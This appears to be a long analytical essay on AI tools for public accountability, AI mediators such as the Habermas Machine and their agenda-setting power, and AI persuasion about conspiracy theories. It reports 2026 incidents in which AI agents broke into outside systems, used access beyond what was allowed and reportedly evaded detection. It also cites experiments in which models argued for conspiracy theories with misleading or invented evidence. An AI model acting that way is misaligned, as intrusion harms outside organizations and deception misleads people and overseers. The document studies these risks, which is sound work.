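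Suppose only 20 percent of hidden faults leave a sign in public records. A perfect AI tool would then catch 20 percent of them. If disclosure rules raised that share to 60 percent, a tool that recognized only half of the signs would catch 30 percent. When most of the evidence is private, a legislature may therefore gain more from requiring companies to publish their test results than from buying better software to analyze what they already publish.

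### How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

In 2026, AI systems from several companies broke into or misused outside computer systems, mostly during training or testing. How these incidents became known shows how much a tool that reads public sources could have found.

| Event | Who discovered it | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations during tests, from April | Not publicly established here; Anthropic knew by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
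| Agents apparently from OpenAI take over a German wiki, from 11 May | Outside researchers, late August; OpenAI officials reportedly already knew | 4 September | The researchers and Reuters |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test, May | The testing firm Irregular, which told Google in late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, with confirmation from Google |
| An OpenAI model breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by mid-August | Late September; OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | Australia's prime minister |
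| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Agents running on Tencent Cloud get around limits on a Chinese map service, from 28 September | Outside researchers, by 4 October | 4 October | The researchers |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI made its own disclosure on 21 July, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). Anthropic then reported that its models had reached real organizations after a configuration error gave them internet access.

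Google's case took longer to become public. Its model was supposed to attack a fictional company, but that company had the same name as a real one (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google at first chose not to publish the incidents because they had caused no damage. It confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal asked, although it said it had informed the affected companies and federal authorities.

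The Australian case took longer still to reach the people affected. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI identified the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the first access on 18 June. (In Australian time the breach happened on 19 June, which makes it 83 days.)

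The agency was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that its staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and that the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized on 28 September for the unauthorized access and for its own response.

OpenAI published six reports on 16 September, between the email and the public announcement, under a new system for disclosing misalignment. They did not include the Medicare breach. For security reasons, OpenAI takes longer to disclose cases that affect outsiders. Users of a reliability tracker based on those reports could not have known that day that a case was missing.

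Such a tracker could have been useful later. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). Its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Software could flag this contradiction in seconds, but only because ABC News had obtained the email. OpenAI may have learned more between the two statements.

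### What a public-source tool could have found first

A tool that reads public sources probably could not have detected the Hugging Face attack before Hugging Face did, because the first evidence was on the company's own servers. The same applies to Google's test, where the victims and the testers held the records. Anthropic's case left at least one public trace, a malicious software package by one of its models on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the package ran on 15 systems. A scanner might have flagged the package without identifying Anthropic's test as its source.

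Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the wiki had received about 10 edits in 20 years before automated accounts began adding thousands of pages on 11 May. About half of the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI. A simple program that watched for sudden activity on old websites could have raised an alarm in May, more than three months before the researchers found the pages. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks when the story came out. At that point, OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own.

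Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* describes six independent investigations that together pointed to roughly 20 more websites. The investigators linked the sites through matching usernames, times and research questions. On 1 October, after a 48-hour investigation using only public data, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported another 55 websites that OpenAI's agents had probed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). The agents it traced had also looked for Australian health statistics. Public data might therefore have revealed the suspicious attempts in Australia in June, though probably not the successful break-in to the Medicare server.

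In the Tencent case, researchers outside the company published their findings while the activity was still going on. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that Tencent then acknowledged that agents in a test of outside models had browsed websites in unintended ways. The researchers could not determine which models controlled the agents.

A public-source tool would probably not have been the first to fully uncover any of the four incidents that involved confirmed break-ins. It could have found the wiki activity without any company's cooperation. However, people led these searches, so the cases show that software could have reached the evidence, but not that existing software would have interpreted it correctly. They also do not show how often such tools would succeed, because nobody can count the incidents that left no public trace and that no company disclosed.

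### Hiding evidence in a crowded record

Companies and governments can adapt to scrutiny by deleting old statements, holding sensitive discussions where no one keeps a record, or publishing so much that the important facts are hard to find.

Volume is the easiest of these to deal with. If the AI company answers a damaging audit with 10,000 short posts, checking them all would cost $100 to $1,000, based on Forethought's estimate of one to ten cents each. Provenance tracing could also show that the posts all repeat the same press release, so that readers count them as one source.

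Goldhaber and Sourbut suggest countering deletion and denial with a record that people can add to but not delete from. Someone who denies a claim or attacks its author then only adds another entry. They admit that storing everything is costly and that bias can return whenever someone summarizes the record. Contributors may also leave out sources or point to the wrong ones, and the record can't include anything that disappeared before someone saved it.

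Secrecy is harder to solve. Forethought expects automated analysis to make people more selective about what they reveal, so the tools could reduce the evidence they depend on. It guesses that they would still do more good than harm because so much public information goes unused, but it isn't confident. Legal duties to disclose would help, as long as someone can check whether companies comply.

### Governments watching their critics

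Software that infers a minister's motives from public records could also infer those of a journalist or a protest organizer. A government could use it to map who works with whom, predict the next protest and look for information it could use to pressure the organizers. Forethought acknowledges that such tools could empower bad actors at least as much as the public.

Forethought's main reply is that the tools should be widely available. Intelligence agencies can already afford this kind of analysis, so making it cheap would mainly help those who can't. This is persuasive for public information, but a government can add tax files, police records and phone data that its critics will never see, and it can arrest people. Equal access to the software would therefore not give critics as much power as the government. Forethought also worries that those who can pay for the most computing power will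 get the best analysis.

Developers can reduce the danger by choosing what goes into a tool. Digital Democracy covers 120 legislators and their official acts, which makes it far less useful for watching private citizens than a database of inferences about anyone in the news. But an official could still use its donation records to find out who paid for a rival's campaign. Goldhaber and Sourbut want sources to be easier to trace, but they don't call for identifying every device or message, and they accept that people sometimes have good reasons to remove identifying details. A whistleblower at the AI company would need to remove such details for protection, although this would make the leaked document harder for a provenance tool to verify.

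## AI mediators in public deliberation and their power over the agenda

Suppose a legislature is deciding how strictly to regulate the testing of AI systems, and several thousand citizens send comments, more than its staff can read closely before the vote. An AI mediator could summarize the comments and draft a statement that most of the citizens would support. In experiments, people have slightly preferred such statements to those written by human mediators, and the AI can write them in seconds. But whoever controls the mediator can shift the result by choosing which questions and drafts people see. Fact-checking wouldn't catch this, because it can be done without any false statements.

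### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people who never spoke to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

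1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model turns the opinions into many possible group statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives 32 as an example.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank these drafts, based on the opinion that the member wrote.
4. Software treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election, with equal weight for each member, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
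5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised drafts, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

The voting rule keeps a draft from losing just because the machine also wrote a close copy that splits its vote. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The model that predicts preferences was small and old, but it had learned from earlier participants' rankings and did better than a much larger model that had only received instructions.

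### What the experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants, all adults living in the UK. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they received training and a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The comparison covered only first statements because the human mediators had no critique round.

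Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques improved the statements. Between 64 and 68 percent of participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one. Participants might have preferred it only because they saw it last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine wrote some of the later statements without the critiques. Participants ranked the statements written with the critiques above those written without them.

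The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after the discussions. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to about one such change in every five groups. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23 to 39 percent.

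When people only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator, they remained as divided as before. But in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator who consults each person privately, whether or not the mediator is an AI.

The researchers also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. This virtual citizens' assembly met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. On five of them, opinion moved in the same direction across groups:

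| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

On asylum and national pride, a minority position became a majority one, which would change the result of a vote. The statistical evidence was fairly strong for the changes on prisons and asylum but marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change.

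To test whether the machine caused these shifts by favoring one side, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved toward a position more often when the machine's statements leaned toward it. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.152), but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so the data do not exclude a modest effect. The check also measured only whether a statement leaned for or against the position under discussion, so it could easily miss a statement that left out a third option.

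### Later trials and the dispute about agreement

Later work, from 2025 and 2026, has mostly tested parts of the process or criticized its goals. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment in which 164 people each played a seller in a dispute with an AI buyer. Some had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator and some had none. This design can show what a mediator does for one human negotiator, but a public consultation has to deal with disagreement among many people.

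*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting an AI representative deliberate for each person. The legislature could then hear from people who have no time for meetings, though each person's opinion would pass through one more model before reaching the mediator.

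Much of the criticism concerns agreement itself. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the Habermas Machine to bring people to agreement and then treated that agreement as evidence of success. A group can also agree on something false, as raters of community notes can, and the machine does not check facts.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement but did not require them to reach it. The machine has to produce a statement every time, so a group cannot end by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a similar argument by Volpe.

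Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. A statement that citizens want outside tests but disagree about who should pay for them would be more useful to the legislature than a vague one that everyone accepts. But the machine selects drafts by predicted approval, which may favor the vague one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, by members of the same team, concedes that maximizing endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements.

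Another objection, raised in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, is that deliberative approaches tend to ignore how organized groups compete for power. An AI company with lobbyists has no reason to accept a compromise just because a group of five citizens did. The legislature should therefore treat the group's statement as evidence of what citizens could accept, and still expect to have to fight for the policy.

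### Polis and its use in Taiwan

Polis, the other main design, shows where people agree and disagree without writing a joint statement. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, but they can't reply. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in every group. The bridging algorithm on X selects notes based on a similar kind of shared support.

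The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan in 2015, when vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic volunteers ran with the government, used it to discuss Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both groups supported some of the same conditions, such as proper insurance for passengers. The government then drew on these points when it wrote new rules for ride services. Polis helped shift the discussion from whether to allow Uber to the terms on which to allow it. The case has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how different the rules would have been without Polis. The government was also free to ignore the result.

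Polis works with votes and makes little use of the reasons people give. For the legislature, it might show that 70 percent of both main groups support outside tests, but not that one group worries about cyberattacks and the other about jobs. Language models can add these reasons by sorting statements into topics and summarizing the arguments. *Agora* (2026) cites work arguing that such additions could help Polis handle more input but could also misrepresent people and concentrate "interpretive power". Anyone can recount the votes, but to check a summary, somebody has to reread the comments and judge whether it is fair.

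### How agenda-setting differs from persuasion and lying

Agenda-setting means influencing a decision by choosing which questions and options people consider. It differs from persuasion and lying because an agenda-setter can change the decision without changing what citizens believe or want, and without telling them anything false.

Suppose most citizens want AI companies to be liable for the damage their systems cause. A company could try to persuade them that liability would slow medical research, or lie about what liability costs in other countries. It could also get the public consultation limited to questions about testing. People would then answer sincerely and the published figures would be correct, but liability would not come up.

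The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). Researchers had usually looked for power by checking who won open conflicts. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also use power to confine politics to issues that do not threaten them. A researcher who studied only the votes on testing would miss the company's power to keep liability from coming to a vote.

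The order of votes matters too. Imagine three equally large groups of citizens who rank three policies differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Outside tests | Published results | Liability |
| Group 2 | Published results | Liability | Outside tests |
| Group 3 | Liability | Outside tests | Published results |

Two groups out of three prefer outside tests to published results, two prefer published results to liability, and two prefer liability to outside tests, so no policy beats both others. If the chair first holds a vote between published results and liability, published results win and then lose to outside tests. If the chair starts with outside tests and published results, outside tests win and then lose to liability. In each case, the winner is the policy that the chair holds back until the last vote.

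Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result in 1976. When proposals differ in two or more respects, such as strictness and cost, usually no proposal beats all the others. A chair can then lead people through a series of majority votes to almost any outcome, even one they all like less than where they started, if they vote for whichever of two proposals they prefer without thinking ahead to later votes. This is possible in principle, but a real chair would need to know everyone's preferences and hold many votes without anybody objecting.

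The Habermas Machine compares all the drafts at once, which avoids the problem of order but not the problem of omission. In the example, liability wins if published results are left out, outside tests win if liability is left out, and published results win if outside tests are left out. A mediator can therefore choose the result by leaving out one option, even if it counts every vote correctly.

### How a proposer gets 70 from a voter who wants 50

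In 1978, the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of how much influence a single proposer can have. In a hypothetical vote on AI testing rules, the options lie on a scale from 0, no outside tests, to 100, where the government must approve every release. The current law is at 30. The median voter, who has half of the others on each side, wants 50. A government agency wants 80, and it alone decides what people vote on. If the proposal fails, the current law stays.

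Voters prefer whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The current law is 20 points from the median voter's ideal of 50, so this voter accepts any proposal from 30 to 70. The agency therefore proposes 70. (The median voter is indifferent at 70, but a proposal of 69 would win outright.) Everyone who wants a stricter law than the median voter also votes for it, so it has a majority. The new law is as far from the median voter's ideal as the old one was, and the agency got it passed without lying or changing anyone's mind.

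In general, if the current law is s, the median voter wants m and the proposer wants something stricter than m, the strictest proposal that passes is 2m − s, as long as s is below m. The proposer gets that or its own ideal, whichever is lower. The worse the current law is for the median voter, the more the proposer can get:

| Current law | Strictest proposal that passes | What the agency gets |
|---|---|---|
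| 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

Anyone who can make the current situation seem worse than it is can widen the range further, though that would be persuasion or lying.

Suppose that an AI company that wants 20 controls the proposals instead, with the current law again at 30. Every proposal that could pass lies between 30 and 70, and the company prefers none of them to the current law, so its best move is to prevent a vote. Bachrach and Baratz had this situation in mind, and it would leave hardly any trace in the voting record.

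An AI mediator that offers the group one draft to accept or reject is in the agency's position. If it offers several, people can choose the draft nearest to what they want, so the result depends on the range of drafts. If the drafts are 50, 60 and 70, the group chooses 50, but if there are 32 drafts between 65 and 75, it chooses 65.

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked drafts against one another and not against the status quo, which can give a mediator even more influence than the agency has. If the drafts are at 75, 80 and 85, the one at 75 wins, although the median voter would rather keep the current law at 30. The critique round offers some protection, since people can write that the draft is too strict. Low endorsement ratings would also be a warning. Including "none of these" in every ranking would be a simple further remedy.

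A mediator that predicts preferences well could also be a better agenda-setter. Suppose the agency doesn't know whether the median voter wants 45 or 50 and considers the two equally likely. With the current law at 30, the strictest law it can get is 60 if the median voter wants 45, and 70 if the median voter wants 50. A proposal of 60 is sure to pass and lands 20 points short of the agency's ideal. A proposal of 70 has an even chance of failing, which would leave the law 50 points short, so the average shortfall is 30 points. The agency therefore proposes 60. If it could use a model to predict exactly what the median voter wants, it would propose 60 in one case and 70 in the other, or 65 on average. The predictions that help the Habermas Machine find a statement people like would, in this example, let a mediator with its own aim move the law an average of five points closer to that aim.

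The Habermas Machine has no known aim of that kind. But a model could have the same effect unintentionally if its training has taught it to keep its drafts within a narrow range that it classifies as moderate.

### Where a mediator can influence the result

The first opportunity to control the agenda comes when somebody writes the question. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández compares this with the political scientist Robert Dahl's requirement that the members of a democratic association control its agenda. He notes that the examples covered horoscopes but not the regulation of big technology companies, and that one was about whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which can suggest that these taxes have already gone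 up a lot. He acknowledges that the questions are not strictly part of the machine and that participants could choose their own. The designers had good reasons to choose the topics for a research study, but a legislature that let a technology company choose them for a real consultation would be giving up much more.

Sorting opinions into groups also involves choices, such as how many groups to use. Suppose that of 100 citizens, 45 want outside tests, 40 want no new rules and 15 want to ban the largest AI systems. If the software looks for two groups, it may put the 15 with the 45 and report that 60 percent favor more regulation. A report based on three groups would also be true, but it would show that 15 percent want a ban.

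A mediator that writes the drafts can leave out a minority's point. Tessler and colleagues checked for this with software that placed each text on a scale between the two sides of a question. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the minority had more to criticize. This is good evidence that the machine did not ignore the smaller side in groups of five, but the scale can't show whether the machine dropped a particular proposal from the minority.

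The system chooses among the drafts using predicted rankings, which may be less accurate for some people than for others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* mentions people who express themselves less clearly or write in nonstandard English. If the model misreads a citizen's comment, that person's vote in the simulated election may count for the wrong draft. The paper also acknowledges that the original system did nothing to ensure a diverse set of drafts beyond excluding exact duplicates.

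Finally, the wording of the summary affects what legislators remember. "Most citizens support outside tests, though some worry about the cost" and "Some citizens worry about the cost of outside tests, though most support them" report the same facts with different emphasis.

### Bias in AI summaries of opinion

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes summaries that systematically omit certain groups from summaries that distort what those groups said. It cites an earlier study in which small language models included left-of-center positions more than other positions when summarizing opinions from social media. Those models are several generations old, so the direction of their bias is weak evidence of how current models are biased.

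The largest test of newer models is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had AI models summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary on how well it represented their opinion and how neutral, informative and useful for policy it was. The researchers used these ratings to train a small AI judge, which then scored summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

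To study minority opinions, the researchers asked 1,000 new participants per question for their views on tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Every model's summaries represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. By comparison, the best and worst models differed by less than 0.1 in overall quality.

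The researchers then used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not the people who wrote them thought so. For most models, these opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers instead split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the difference. The two ways of finding minorities identified almost entirely different people. Those who felt alone often wrote hesitantly and said fairly common things, while those who wrote the most unusual comments often didn't know their comments were unusual.

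These results are concerning, but they do not show that the summaries were unfair. A summary that gives each opinion space in proportion to its support will represent rare opinions less fully than common ones. The scores also came from an AI judge whose ratings correlated moderately with human judgments (about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect). That was much better than the next-best model's 0.20, but the judge could still miss unusual opinions in a summary.

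For a legislature, rare comments can be the most valuable. If 3,000 people write that they are worried about AI and one engineer explains that a certain test can't detect a certain fault, a proportional summary would leave out the engineer's point. Summarizing public comments therefore also requires a separate search for specific, checkable information, which the legislature could give to experts regardless of how many people mentioned it.

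These problems get harder with more participants. In the experiment, summary quality rose until the models had about 100 opinions and then leveled off. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that with 1,000 opinions, a person already has difficulty telling whether a statement reflects opinions that nobody expressed. The paper proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statement at each level.

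But somebody has to assign people to tables. If each level followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters (216 people, or less than 22 percent of the total) could decide the outcome. The Habermas Machine gives minorities some weight, so this is a worst case, and random seating would make it very unlikely. The organizers would have to publish how they drew the seats.

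### Tests for hidden agenda-setting

Rerunning a mediator on the same comments can help distinguish bias from chance. Suppose a fair mediator would leave liability out of its summary one time in five. A single omission is then weak evidence of bias. But a fair mediator would omit it from ten reruns in a row only about one time in ten million (0.2¹⁰), so chance would be a very poor explanation. Running other companies' models on the same comments could show whether the omission is peculiar to one of them. It won't reveal a fault that they all share, such as the one in the summary experiment, where all 18 models represented self-described minorities less well.

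The operator could also publish every draft, including the rejected ones, with the predicted rankings. Outsiders could then recount the simulated election, much as they can recalculate which notes X should display. Participants could check and correct the machine's predictions of their preferences, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* recommends exploring. If the machine predicts that a citizen prefers weak rules when the citizen asked for strict ones, the error is easy to spot. But publication can't expose drafts that the machine never wrote, and in the model above, the power comes from leaving drafts out.

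Letting participants add their own drafts would therefore help more. In the Romer–Rosenthal example, a citizen's proposal of 50 would defeat the agency's 70, because the median voter and everyone who wants a weaker law prefer 50. With thousands of participants, nobody could read every draft, so organizers might require a certain number of supporters before a draft goes to a vote. The threshold should be low enough for a minority to reach.

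Participants can set the question in the same way, by proposing topics before the consultation and voting on them. This is the most direct answer to Palomo Hernández and the best protection against a company that wants to keep liability out of the discussion. But it takes time, and well-organized groups may flood the process with their own topics. If the organizers use AI to merge thousands of proposed questions into ten, the AI again has power over the agenda, this time before the consultation begins.

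Human summaries are an imperfect standard for AI summaries because people also leave things out. Outside raters in the Habermas Machine study found no significant difference between human and machine statements in fairness or in coverage of the minority. A more practical test is for staff to draw 30 comments at random and check whether the summary covers each one. If the summary omits a view that 10 percent of participants hold, the sample will include at least one comment with that view about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). For a view that 1 percent hold, the figure is only 26 percent, and staff would need about 300 comments to reach 95 percent.

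*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) suggests a standard document in which the makers of such tools describe what the tools do and depend on. According to its sample document for the Habermas Machine, the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The document would be more useful against hidden agenda-setting if it also stated who wrote the questions, how many drafts the machine produced and whether participants could add any.

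None of these checks would be very expensive compared with running a citizens' assembly. Random sampling and participants' drafts are the most useful because they don't depend on another AI model being fair.

### Human facilitators set agendas too

Defenders of AI mediators can reply that power over the agenda is not new, and that a legislature would still have agenda-setters if it refused to use AI mediators. The chair of a meeting decides who speaks next, a facilitator decides what to write on the whiteboard, and a parliamentary committee can let a bill die without a vote. Human mediators also have opinions, and in the Habermas Machine study, outside raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's own view.

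The reply is a good reason to judge AI mediators against real facilitators rather than an ideal. But bias can have a larger effect when one model runs many meetings. If 1,000 facilitators each run one meeting, and each pushes the result by about 10 points in a random direction, their influences mostly cancel out and the average moves by only about 0.3 points (10/√1,000). If one model runs all 1,000 meetings and pushes each by 3 points in the same direction, the average moves by 3 points. A model that is fairer than any single facilitator could therefore distort a national consultation more than many separate facilitators would.

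Participants may also find it harder to notice when an AI mediator omits something. In an ordinary meeting, people hear one another and can object when the facilitator's summary leaves something out. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, they communicate only with the machine, so a citizen whose proposal disappears can't know whether others made the same one. This privacy does let people express unpopular opinions without embarrassment. Organizers could keep most of that benefit and still let participants check for omissions by publishing the opinions without names after everyone has written.

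People may trust an AI mediator for the wrong reasons. In a response to the Habermas Machine study, summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Someone who assumes that an algorithm has no point of view may examine its drafts less critically than those of a facilitator from the company that trained it.

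However, an AI mediator may be easier to hold to account than a human facilitator, who can't repeat a meeting with the same people and no memory of the earlier sessions. Auditors can rerun an AI mediator many times in an afternoon, changing one opinion at a time to see how the statement changes. To make this possible, the operator must give outsiders the comments, the drafts and access to the exact version of the model used in the consultation. A human facilitator could also treat the AI's drafts as suggestions, edit them and let the group discuss them openly, so that participants can object before the wording is final.

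## Whether the power to inform is also the power to manipulate

An AI can steer people by leaving things out, such as a draft when it mediates for a group or a fact when it assists a single reader. Suppose a legislator asks an assistant whether outside tests delay the release of AI systems. The assistant describes three real releases that tests held up for months but doesn't mention 47 others in which the testers finished on time. The legislator concludes that tests usually cause delays, although they did so in only 6 percent of cases.

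Informing people means improving their picture of the world with accurate information, whatever they then decide. Persuading means trying to bring them to a particular conclusion, which an honest advocate can do with good arguments. Manipulating means bringing them to it by bypassing their judgment, for example by lying or creating a false impression. The assistant's answer is a hard case because every sentence in it is true, so software that checked each sentence separately would find nothing to correct. One test is whether the legislator would keep the conclusion after seeing the 47 missing cases. The legislator would presumably drop it, so the answer failed to inform. Whether it was also manipulative depends on why the assistant picked those three. Someone may have instructed it to discourage testing laws, or its search may have returned only the delays because delays make news.

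The symmetry claim is that an AI system that can correct people's beliefs can corrupt them equally well. If that is right, epistemic tools don't help people inform others more than they help people manipulate them, and the argument's third premise is false.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The claim grew out of an encouraging study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered that evidence with facts. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker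 rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims as true, 0.8 percent as misleading and none as false.

The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory after talking to the chatbot. The journal Science also issued a notice, summarized in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, about inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers released a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*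 that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

People have been publishing rebuttals of conspiracy theories about UFOs and the moon landing for decades. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could also counter new theories, in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The 1,514 participants either talked with the chatbot, read a fact sheet with 15 items or chatted about cats and dogs, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. The chatbot could counter the new theories too, although it was instructed to admit when nobody yet knew enough to draw a conclusion.

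It doesn't seem to matter much whether people know they are talking to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when participants think the AI is human. This suggests that the evidence in the messages changes people's minds, and raises the question of whether invented evidence would change them too.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

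Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested that question in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, with an average rating of about 55. The AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

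| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows support the symmetry claim, since the difference between the two directions is too small to distinguish from chance. The standard model promoted the theory in 97 percent of conversations, so its safeguards made no noticeable difference.

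The third row is the best evidence against the claim. Instructing the model to argue only with accurate and truthful material made promoting the theory about 60 percent less effective, while debunking stayed almost as effective. The share of false claims in the AI's case for the theory fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. In about 15 percent of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it as it laid out accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points.

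But when the truth-constrained model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as the standard model's, so a rule against false statements removes only part of the danger. The model chose suggestive facts, left out context and arranged true statements to imply a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", and the assistant with its three delayed releases would also be paltering if it had picked them on purpose.

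When asked to promote a theory, GPT-5.2, a fourth model in the last experiment, argued against it in 62.5 percent of cases, and belief fell by 14 points. Evidently, a developer can build a capable model that is much better at debunking than at deceiving. But the other three models complied in 88 to 97 percent of cases, so a propagandist could have chosen one of them. The experimenters allowed all four models to invent evidence, and Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made false claims more than 80 percent of the time when promoting the theories.

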